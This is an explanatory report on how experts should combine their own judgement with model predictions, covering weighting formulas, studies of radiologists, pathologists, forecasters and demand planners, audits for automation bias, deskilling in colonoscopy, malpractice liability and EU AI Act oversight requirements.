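Suppose the manager of an emergency department expects 120 patients tomorrow and a model predicts 100. Neither is too high or too low on average. The manager's errors have a spread (standard deviation) of h = 10 patients, and the model's have a spread of k = 6. The correlation between their errors, c, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together. If the combined estimate gives the model a weight of w and the manager the rest, the square of its error spread is:

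w²k² + (1 − w)²h² + 2w(1 − w)chk

This is smallest when:

w = (h² − chk) ÷ (h² + k² − 2chk)

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the model | Combined estimate | Its error spread | Error spread of a simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 105 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 102 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 100 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

When the errors are unrelated, adding the manager's estimate reduces the spread from the model's 6 to 5.1, even though the manager is much less accurate. At a correlation of 0.5 almost all of that gain is gone, and at 0.6 the manager's estimate adds nothing. In general, the less accurate estimate adds nothing when the correlation equals the smaller spread divided by the larger, here 6 ÷ 10. Above that correlation, the formula gives the model a weight above 1, which would move the combined estimate past the model's figure and away from the manager's. Few organisations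 know the correlation well enough to justify that, so it is safer to cap the weight at 1.

When the expert goes first, the weight of advice should equal the best weight. An organisation can estimate all three inputs to the best weight from past errors, but it needs many cases. With 30 cases, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.17 to 0.73, and the best weight could then be anything from 0.78 upwards. A simple average needs no such estimates and works well when the expert and the model are about equally accurate. In this example, the average beats the model alone only if the correlation is below 0.07.

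### How seeing the model first affects the combination

Suppose the manager sees the model's figure first and always answers halfway between it and their own unaided estimate. If their unaided errors were unrelated to the model's, the errors in their new figures have a spread of 5.8 and a correlation of 0.51 with the model's errors. The manager now looks about as accurate as the model. Someone who combines the two figures as if they were independent will calculate a spread of 4.2, but the true spread is 5.1.

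The combined estimate hardly changes in this example, because the manager's shift is always the same size and the weights can compensate for it, so the harm is false confidence. There is more harm if the model's output changes what the expert looks at, because no formula can recover information that never entered the expert's estimate. For example, radiologists made less use of a patient's history once an AI prediction was on the screen.

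Forming a view before consulting the model doesn't make the expert's errors completely independent of the model's. A doctor and a model that read the same blurred X-ray may miss the same tumour. The expert's view adds most when it draws on evidence the model didn't have.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Agarwal and colleagues (last revised November 2025) studied experimentally how 227 radiologists combined their own view of chest X-rays with an AI's. The experiment varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history. The radiologists gave the probability of each abnormality and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The AI was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image. Five experienced chest specialists supplied the reference diagnoses.

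The researchers used three designs. In the largest, no radiologist saw the same patient twice. In another, 33 radiologists assessed the same 60 patients under all four combinations of with or without the AI and with or without the patient's history, waiting at least two weeks before assessing a patient again. In the third, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

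The main analysis covered two broad categories of abnormality. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' probability estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to the reference diagnosis on average.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal Bayesian reasoner. In simplified form, their model is:

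log of final odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log of the radiologist's own odds)

For the ideal reasoner, b and d are both 1, and the AI's evidence includes only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading. The best-fitting values were 0.26 for b and 0.87 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. In the best-fitting version of the model, they also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

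Under-weighting alone would not have made the radiologists worse, because moving too little in the right direction still brings them closer to the right answer. Ignoring the correlation is more harmful because it can move them in the wrong direction. Suppose an abnormality is present in 20% of patients. A radiologist sees a patch and estimates a 70% chance of the abnormality, and the AI estimates 40%. A radiologist who ignores the correlation treats the 40% as further support, since it is above the base rate, and moves up. But if the AI usually gives 60% for patches like this one, its 40% is a reason to move down.

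In about a quarter of assessments, the radiologists updated in the right direction and not too far, and the AI brought their probabilities 11 points closer to the reference. In 22%, they updated in the wrong direction and ended up 4 points further away. In the other 54%, they updated in the right direction but might have overshot, and ended up 3 points further away on average. Weighted by frequency, these effects cancel almost exactly, which is why the AI had no average benefit.

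Agarwal and colleagues then used the data to calculate who should decide each case, accounting for errors and the radiologist's time. If a missed abnormality cost less than about $100, the AI would decide nearly every case. If it cost far more, radiologists would take part in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. According to RSNA, Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the paper, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued in a 2025 editorial for clearly separating the roles of AI systems and radiologists.

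The case for separate roles depends on how these radiologists used the AI, and better training might change how they use it. Nobody tested the recommended division of cases in a clinic, and the calculation considered one abnormality at a time. The AI was an academic system published in 2019. A more accurate one would probably take over more cases, but its predictions would still overlap with what radiologists see in the image.

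Another option is to let a formula combine the two views. The researchers calculated that the best combination of the AI's prediction and the probability a radiologist gave with the patient's history but without the AI would score 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The formula needs the expert's initial judgement, which is a practical reason to record it. But experts who know a formula will discount their answers may start to exaggerate them.

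### Whether combinations beat the better of the two

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 where people were more accurate alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was more accurate alone. Two tasks from an earlier study, which used the same design for both, illustrate this difference.

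| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. People who spot fake reviews only slightly better than chance, for example, have no sound basis for choosing which of the AI's verdicts to reject. This explanation is plausible, but the pooled data cannot confirm it. The comparison is also slightly biased against combinations, because it sets them against the higher of two measured scores, the human's alone and the AI's alone, and luck tends to inflate the higher score a little.

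Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated their 2024 analysis to cover generative AI, pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost all of them new to the analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Stronger models have not removed this shortfall, but it is not clear that it has grown, because the interval overlaps with the one from 2024.

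One finding from 2024 did not clearly hold up, because people who were better than the AI no longer gained much from working with it. People who were worse than the AI gained a lot compared with working alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as suggestions for further experiments, because studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

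AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so its results lag behind the latest models.

### Forecasting with language models

Forecasts of political and economic events provide another test because they can be checked against what happened. In a 2024 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, 991 people answered six forecasting questions with help from a language model. One version of the model followed the methods of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, while another was deliberately overconfident and ignored base rates. Both versions made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate than those of a control group, which used a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. Excluding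 one unusual question, the gains were 41% with the superforecasting version and 29% with the overconfident one.

The poor assistant helped a lot, which suggests that some of the benefit came from having a capable model to search for considerations and discuss them, regardless of its own forecast. The experiment used a version of GPT-4 and did not set out to study professional forecasters, who have more to lose from bad advice.

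Other work supports keeping the two forecasts separate and combining them afterwards. In another 2024 study, Schoenegger and colleagues showed two language models the median human forecast. This made the models 17% to 28% more accurate, but averaging their original forecasts with the human ones worked better. The same year, Danny Halawi and colleagues built a system with an average Brier score of 0.179, worse than the human crowd's 0.149. An average that gave the crowd four times the system's weight scored 0.146. Adding the less accurate forecasts improved the crowd's score only slightly, but the weighting formula predicts such a gain when errors are not too strongly correlated.

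The best models have since come much closer to the best people. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters still beat the best language model, GPT-4.5, on its ForecastBench test, scoring 0.081 to the model's 0.101. Assuming a linear trend, it expected models to catch up around late 2026. That summer, an AI system from the British company Mantic had finished eighth in a forecasting tournament on the website Metaculus. These results are a year old, and an extrapolation can't show that models have now caught up, so a forecaster choosing weights should use current scores for the type of question being forecast.

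If people and models do become equally accurate, the best weight on each will be one half, however correlated their errors are. The correlation will still affect how much averaging helps. Averaging two equally accurate forecasts reduces the spread of errors by 29% if their errors are unrelated, but by only 5% if the correlation is 0.8. A forecaster who reads the same news summary as the model, or asks the model to write it, will have less to add.

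### Which adjustments to company forecasts helped

For decades, planners in companies have received a statistical forecast of demand for each product and changed it when they thought it was wrong. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 such forecasts with actual sales at four companies. The adjustments improved average accuracy at three of them. Larger adjustments tended to help more, small ones often reduced accuracy, and downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones.

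*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, gives the following figures for the three manufacturers. "Small" and "large" mean below and above the median size.

| | Upward adjustments | Downward adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Small adjustments in the right direction | 55% | 63% |
| Large adjustments in the right direction | 74% | 79% |
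| Median error, before and after | 20.2% → 17.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
| Mean error, before and after | 29.1% → 39.6% | 46.9% → 26.6% |

Small upward adjustments went in the right direction barely more than half the time. The typical upward adjustment still helped slightly, but some were so wrong that they raised the average error by about 10 percentage points. The measure exaggerates this, because a forecast of 300 units when 100 sell counts as a 200% error, while a forecast of 100 when 300 sell counts as only 67%. But about a third of upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, regardless of how error is measured.

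Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, attribute the difference between large and small adjustments to planners' reasons for making them. A planner who makes a large change has to defend it if it fails, so they usually have solid information, such as news of a lost customer. Many small changes seemed to be made only to show that someone had reviewed the forecast. Fildes and Goodwin attribute the failures of upward adjustments to optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing.

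They also calculated that the manufacturers' adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 points, and that banning upward adjustments would have raised the improvement to over 20. But the 2006 figures suggest that the 20 points are an average over downward adjustments alone, while the 3.6 points are an average over all the adjusted forecasts. If so, the comparison is misleading, and the improvement with a ban would be about 9 points when averaged over all the adjusted forecasts. That is still more than double, but a ban would also prevent the upward adjustments that improve forecasts.

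The fourth company, a retailer, looked much worse, as its upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. The planners turned out to be estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, which is higher than the most likely demand. Because their figures and the model's were estimates of different quantities, no weighting of the two would have made sense. A doctor who says "probably pneumonia" because it is the diagnosis that most urgently needs treatment can cause the same confusion.

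More recent evidence is less encouraging about the value of planners' knowledge. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy for only slightly more than half of products. The researchers found little evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked, and planners often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. A statistical correction for planners' usual biases improved the adjusted forecasts.

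### The broken leg

In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl described a case in which anyone should overrule a formula. The formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to appear in its data, but a broken leg is enough to keep him at home.

Meehl, a leading advocate of formulas, used the case to show that an expert should overrule a formula only because of a fact that is reliable, clearly relevant to the outcome and missing from the model's inputs. He, Robyn Dawes and David Faust wrote in 1989 that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, and so make more wrong corrections than right ones.

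A sales promotion or a symptom can meet these conditions if the model does not account for it. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy patch on an X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pus from pneumonia, while its absence makes cancer more likely. An AI that receives only the image cannot consider whether the patient has a cough.

Before adjusting a model's prediction for a fact, an expert should check that the model lacks it. If a company runs the same promotion every June, the past sales already include its effect, and adding it again would count it twice. A language model given the whole patient record may already have information about the patient's cough. Broken-leg cases, in which the expert knows a decisive fact that the model lacks, should become rarer as models receive more information, although a model can receive a fact and still fail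 to use it.

### Algorithm aversion

Experts also reject good output when they have no such fact, and algorithm aversion is one possible reason. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey gave it that name in 2015, reporting experiments in which people chose between a model's forecasts and a person's. People who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it, and they seemed to lose confidence in a model faster than in a person who made the same kind of mistake.

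One mistake is usually weak evidence that a model is unreliable. If a model has been right in 85 of 100 cases, another error lowers its accuracy from 85% to 84%. An error matters more when it exposes a class of failures, such as misreading every X-ray taken with a portable machine.

In experiments published in 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that laypeople gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professionals who made national security forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. Dislike of AI doesn't explain the radiologists' behaviour in Agarwal's experiment, since only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought the AI was inaccurate. Experts may instead find their own reasons more convincing because they can examine them.

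Whatever the cause, under-weighting the model can make the combined estimate less accurate. If the emergency manager gives the model a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.74, the error spread of the combined estimate is 7.2, even if the manager's errors and the model's are unrelated. That is better than the manager alone but worse than accepting the model's figure without thinking about it.

### A rule for disagreement

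These findings support a rule for disagreements large enough to change the decision. The expert starts from the model's answer if the model's record is clearly better than their own, or from a weighted combination of the two answers if both records are good. To depart from that starting point, the expert names a fact the model lacks, checks it, adjusts by a stated amount and logs the change.

Experts who must name a fact to justify an adjustment can't adjust the forecast just because they feel uneasy or want to leave their mark on it. The fact also has to be checked, because people can explain almost anything. Fildes and Goodwin watched managers find an explanation for every movement in a sales graph, including the random ones. In their survey, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

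Where possible, experts should base the size of the adjustment on similar past cases. If the last five comparable promotions sold 5%, 10%, 20%, 25% and 40% more than the model predicted, the average is 20%, so a forecast of 600 units becomes 720. This also limits optimism, since a planner who wants to enter 900 has to explain why this promotion will exceed the model's forecast by a larger percentage than any of the five did.

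An expert making a diagnosis can adjust the odds. In this invented case, a doctor and a model disagree about a patch on a 68-year-old man's chest X-ray.

| Item | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| Question | Is the patch pneumonia? |
| Doctor's initial judgement | 40% |
| Model's answer, from the X-ray alone | 80% |
| Fact the model lacks | No cough or fever in the past three weeks |
| Check | Patient and wife asked separately. Temperature normal. No medicine that would hide a fever. |
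| Adjustment | Odds multiplied by 0.25 |
| Final judgement | 50%. CT scan ordered. |

The model's 80% corresponds to odds of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The doctor estimates that 15% of patients with pneumonia and a patch like this have neither cough nor fever, compared with 60% of patients whose patch has another cause. Having neither symptom is therefore a quarter as common with pneumonia as with another cause (0.15 ÷ 0.60 = 0.25). The odds fall to 4 × 0.25 = 1, a probability of 50%.

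The doctor should not combine this 50% with the initial 40%, which already reflects both the X-ray and the missing cough. Treating the two original opinions as independent would be a worse mistake, because it counts the X-ray twice. Starting from even odds, it gives odds of 0.67 × 4 = 2.67, or 73%. Averaging the two opinions gives 60%, but it would give 60% even if the patient's wife said he had been coughing all week. Under the rule, her report would remove the reason for the adjustment, and the estimate would return to 80%.

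The result depends on the doctor's estimate of how much the missing symptoms matter. If the right multiplier is 0.15, the probability of pneumonia is 38%, and if it is 0.5, the probability is 67%. The result also depends on whether the model's 80% is accurate for patients like this one. Writing down the multiplier lets a colleague dispute it, which is much harder when the doctor has written only "clinical judgement".

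A strict demand for a named fact would discard knowledge that experts cannot put into words. An experienced nurse, for example, may sense that a patient is deteriorating before any measurement shows it. The rule can let an unexplained doubt trigger another examination or a second opinion, while still requiring a checked fact to dismiss a model's warning. If a nurse's unexplained doubts later turn out to be right often, according to the log, they should be given weight of their own.

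## Checking that the practice works

To test whether forming a view first protects its experts, a team can give them archived cases with known answers and attach wrong advice to some. Daily work is a poor test because many cases never get a confirmed answer and a good model makes too few mistakes to study.

The known answers should come from evidence such as a biopsy or the later course of the illness, which is more reliable than another look at the same image. The experts work through the cases in a human-first workflow. The auditor counts harmful switches among cases where the expert was right at first and the advice was wrong, and useful switches among cases where the expert was wrong at first and the advice was right. A single rate for all changes of mind would mix good decisions with bad ones.

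The audit also needs a control, in which the experts look at cases again without advice. People change some answers on a second look anyway, and without a control the auditor would attribute all of these changes to the model.

Planted errors should include missed findings as well as false alarms. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. An audit that planted only false alarms could not reveal such omissions.

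An audit is needed even when records show that everyone has been trained. In the trial of physicians trained in AI literacy, all 44 had completed a 20-hour programme, yet wrong suggestions in three of the six written cases made their reasoning less accurate. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the harm.

### The pathology study

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) is a useful model of how to measure reliance. The 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images alone, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images. One common genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true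 figure.

The researchers used a real AI system instead of planting errors. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. A real system's errors are more realistic than planted ones, but an auditor who relies on them cannot choose how many there will be.

The study's headline automation bias rate is 7%, or 38 harmful switches in 560 AI-assisted estimates. The 560 include estimates where the AI was right or the pathologist began wrong, and neither kind could produce a harmful switch. Dividing the 38 by the number of estimates where the pathologist began right and the AI was wrong would give a more informative rate, showing how often wrong advice overturned a right judgement. That rate would be 16% if there were 240 such estimates and 32% if there were 120. The researchers published their data, so others can calculate it.

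The 25% threshold also makes the count crude. If the true figure is 30%, a pathologist who moves from 26% to 24% is counted as making a harmful switch, but one who moves from 35% to 80% is not.

To use the full estimates, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a regression, which finds the weights that best predict the final answers:

final estimate = constant + b × (own first estimate) + c × (AI's estimate)

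| Estimates included | Weight on own first estimate (b) | Weight on the AI (c) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No time limit | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten-second limit | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| AI closer to the truth than the pathologist | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI further from the truth than the pathologist | 0.64 | 0.30 |

For the same first estimate, the final answer was 4.4 points higher when the AI's figure was 10 points higher. The pathologists gave good advice much more weight than bad advice, which suggests they could partly tell the two apart. Their average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points without the AI to 12.0 with it, although some of that gain could come from practice because the AI round always came second.

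Pathologists gave the AI more weight under time pressure, but they made 19 harmful switches in each condition. After a harmful switch, the average error was 27.8 points with the time limit and 19.4 without it. With so few cases and such varied errors, chance could explain that gap. The evidence that pathologists relied more on the AI under time pressure is stronger, because a separate comparison of each pathologist's reliance in the two conditions found a statistically significant increase.

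The study's main weakness is that the pathologists never repeated the task without AI. An estimate made two weeks later will differ from the first one even if the pathologist ignores the AI, so some of the 38 harmful switches and 29 useful ones probably reflected ordinary inconsistency.

The regression has the same problem. Suppose the true percentages have a spread of 20 points, and the first reading, the second reading and the AI's figure each have unrelated errors with a spread of 10. A pathologist who never saw the AI's figure would appear to give it a weight of 400 ÷ 900 = 0.44, because the second reading and the AI's figure both tend to be close to the true percentage. If the pathologist instead repeated the same error each time, the apparent weight would be zero. The real pathologists were presumably between these two cases, so part of the published 0.44 may not be due to the AI's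 influence. A third round without AI would have shown how large that part was.

### A worked audit

In this invented audit, eight radiologists each judge whether 100 archived X-rays show a fracture, once before and once after seeing a model's advice. The advice is right on 75 X-rays and wrong on 25. Each radiologist also judges 100 similar X-rays twice without advice. For simplicity, the number of correct first judgements is the same in both sets.

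| | Advice wrong, first judgement right | Advice right, first judgement wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 160 of 200 | 120 of 600 |
| Switched after seeing the advice | 24 (15%) | 72 (60%) |
| Changed on an unaided second look | 8 (5%) | 12 (10%) |
| Difference | 10 points | 50 points |

The 95% interval for the harmful-switch rate is:

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 160) ≈ 0.15 ± 0.055

The interval for the harmful-switch rate is roughly 9% to 21%. The best estimate of the harm from the advice is the 10-point difference from the control, with an interval of roughly 3 to 17 points. Both intervals assume that the readings are independent, but some readers switch more readily than others. Even a slight correlation among each reader's answers (0.05) would widen the interval for the harmful-switch rate to about 7% to 23%.

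The audit is too small to rank individuals. A radiologist who makes three harmful switches in 20 opportunities has an observed rate of 15%, but the true rate could be from 3% to 38%. The auditor should still look at how the 24 switches are distributed, because one person making 12 of them would call for a different response than each person making three.

To estimate the effect on ordinary work, the team has to adjust for how often the model is really wrong. Suppose it is wrong in 5% of ordinary cases, and the radiologists' accuracy and switching rates stay the same. In 1,000 cases, the advice would be wrong in 50. The radiologists would start with the right answer in 40 of those and switch to a wrong one in six. The advice would be right in the other 950 cases. They would start with a wrong answer in 190 of those, switch to the right one in 114 and keep the wrong one in 76. This team makes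 far more errors by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. If its managers had counted only harmful switches, they would have encouraged more scepticism and probably made the results worse.

### What a test cannot show

Planted errors are usually much more common than real ones. In the invented audit, a quarter of the advice was wrong. Experts who notice frequent mistakes, or who know they are being tested, may be more careful than they would be at work, which would make the audit underestimate over-reliance. But experts may also take less care because a mistake on an archived case harms nobody, and the audit would then overestimate over-reliance. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility in their own experiment.

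Making planted errors rarer helps but takes more of readers' time. If one case in 20 contains an error, each reader has to review 500 cases to see 25 errors. At two minutes a case, that takes almost 17 hours. A team could spread the cases over several months and mix them with routine practice cases, which would also make the test less obvious. Staff should know in advance that the practice cases include planted errors, even if they don't know which ones.

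An audit of experts can also miss faults in the model. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, an evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time and would struggle to notice this pattern, so someone has to compare the model's output with outcomes across many patients.

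### Signs that the first step has become a formality

Between audits, the initial records can show whether experts are still forming a view before they open the model.

| Sign | How to check | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Initial entries made within seconds | Compare with the same person's reading times before the model arrived | The cases were easy |
| Blank or vague entries, such as "abnormal, 50%" | Ask a colleague to work out from the entry what the expert thought and why | There was an emergency |
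| Initial judgements that match the model suspiciously well | See whether they also match planted errors | The expert and the model are both usually right |
| No overrides | Compare with the number expected from the model's error rate | There were too few cases |

High agreement between an expert's first judgements and the model's advice is only weak evidence that the expert saw the advice first. If an expert is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, a model is right on 85% and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 71% (0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15). Easy cases raise the figure because both get them right. Errors planted in the advice are a better test, since an expert who has not seen the advice has no particular reason to make the same mistakes. In the invented audit, the radiologists' first judgements matched the planted errors 20% of the time. A radiologist whose first judgements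 matched 60% of them had probably seen the advice before making an entry.

The number of cases also determines what a lack of overrides means. If a model is wrong 5% of the time and an expert catches half of its mistakes, the expert has a 36% chance (0.975⁴⁰) of making no justified overrides in 40 cases, and about a 1 in 25,000 chance in 400. Sánchez suggests tracking how often clinicians override a model as a safety indicator, but notes that nobody has validated this yet.

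An expert who expects the model to catch anything they miss may search less thoroughly, even if the record of their first reading looks careful. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a mammography experiment in which people detected less when they expected AI support. Teams should therefore also check how accurate the initial judgements are, and compare them with unaided readings from before they had the model.

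When managers see these signs, they should talk to staff about the workflow. If managers punish quick entries, staff will leave the window open for two minutes and then type the same thing.

### Loss of skill

Experts who rely on a model may become less able to work without it. Budzyń and colleagues found evidence of this among doctors who perform colonoscopies (camera examinations of the large bowel). Their main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) or a cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

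In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. From then on, the date of a patient's examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

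| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. This seems more likely than a loss of basic ability within three months, since the doctors had decades of experience.

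There are good reasons to doubt that the AI caused the whole fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, and the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

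The results with AI raise another doubt. Across 20 randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points on average. If the only change in Poland had been in doctors' vigilance without AI, the rate with AI should have been well above the original 28.4%. It was below 28.4%, which suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed too, or that AI helped little in these centres.

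The fall was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. It fell most at the centres where it had been highest. Unusually high rates tend to fall on the next measurement even if nothing has changed, and the researchers acknowledge that this could explain part of the result. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination hardly changed.

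Later evidence is mixed. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a three-year Japanese study of 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. Doctors with detection rates of at least 25% before the study kept improving when they worked without AI, and those with lower rates showed no significant change. This is reassuring because the study lasted much longer than the Polish one. But it was not randomised and used a single centre, and the doctors may have improved through ordinary learning, which would have been faster without AI.

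A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer in the examinations without AI. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors from dangerous growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones. But invasive cancers are usually harder to overlook than small adenomas, so the difference may instead be because sicker patients happened to have examinations without AI. That would also make the study's other comparisons less reliable.

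*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on loss of skill inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither improvement nor decline. Together, the studies make loss of skill a reasonable concern but do not establish that AI causes it.

### Whether regular unaided work helps

No trial shows that regular work without AI preserves skill, though it is the obvious precaution. In a letter about the Polish study published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. They argue that doctors may turn to other useful tasks when AI takes over part of the work, and that this is unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI fails. Another letter recommends periodic sessions without AI for trainees. Budzyń and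 colleagues replied that researchers first need to establish whether the effect is real.

After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it. If AI caused the decline, that much unaided practice did not prevent it. In the Japanese study, only half of the examination rooms had AI, and unaided performance did not decline. Neither study compared doctors who did more unaided work with doctors who did less, so neither can show whether unaided work helps or how much is enough.

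A human-first workflow includes some unaided work in every case, which may help experts stay in practice if they take the first reading seriously. It also produces a running record of their unaided accuracy with little extra work. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a team would need about 820 examinations in each period, far more than one doctor performs in three months.

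Quicker measures make regular checks easier. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports that Norway's national endoscopy registry uses the share of examinations in which doctors find a polyp of at least 5 mm as a substitute for the adenoma rate. A team should record a baseline for its chosen measure before it starts using the model. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the unaided groups in some trials performed worse than usual because the doctors had already got used to AI, which would make the AI's benefit look larger than it was.

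### Blame for overruling a model

Recording an initial judgement may also protect an expert legally. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment in which 282 people read about an invented lawsuit. An AI had correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered permanent brain damage. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

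When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 11 to 33 percentage points, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the study appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026.

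Participants may have been reacting to the order of the readings or to the fact that there were two. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because it did not include a radiologist who read twice after seeing the AI's flag. AJMC (2026), a managed-care publication, notes that the results may not predict real verdicts and that nobody knows whether a double reading would reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality. It is also unclear how jurors would treat a doctor whose record shows a correct first judgement and then a harmful change to it, but such a record could help the patient's lawyers.

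In the experiment, the radiologist who read twice was just as wrong as the one who read once, and the patient suffered the same injury. If real courts responded the same way, hospitals would have a reason to require a first reading even if it didn't improve care. A quick, careless entry for the first reading might provide much of the legal protection, so hospitals that adopt the workflow for legal reasons need to watch especially closely for signs that this reading has become a formality.

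Telling jurors how often a model errs also seems to reduce how much they blame the doctor. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes similar experiments by the same research group. When a radiologist missed an abnormality that the AI had flagged, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in a brain bleed case and 78.7% in a lung cancer case. Fewer did when they learned the AI's error rate. The researchers worry that fear of blame will lead doctors to order unnecessary scans.

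Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, had received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. The article advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a model's recommendation, and "the model recommended it" does not count as a reason.

### What EU and US rules require

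Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, and to disregard or override it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

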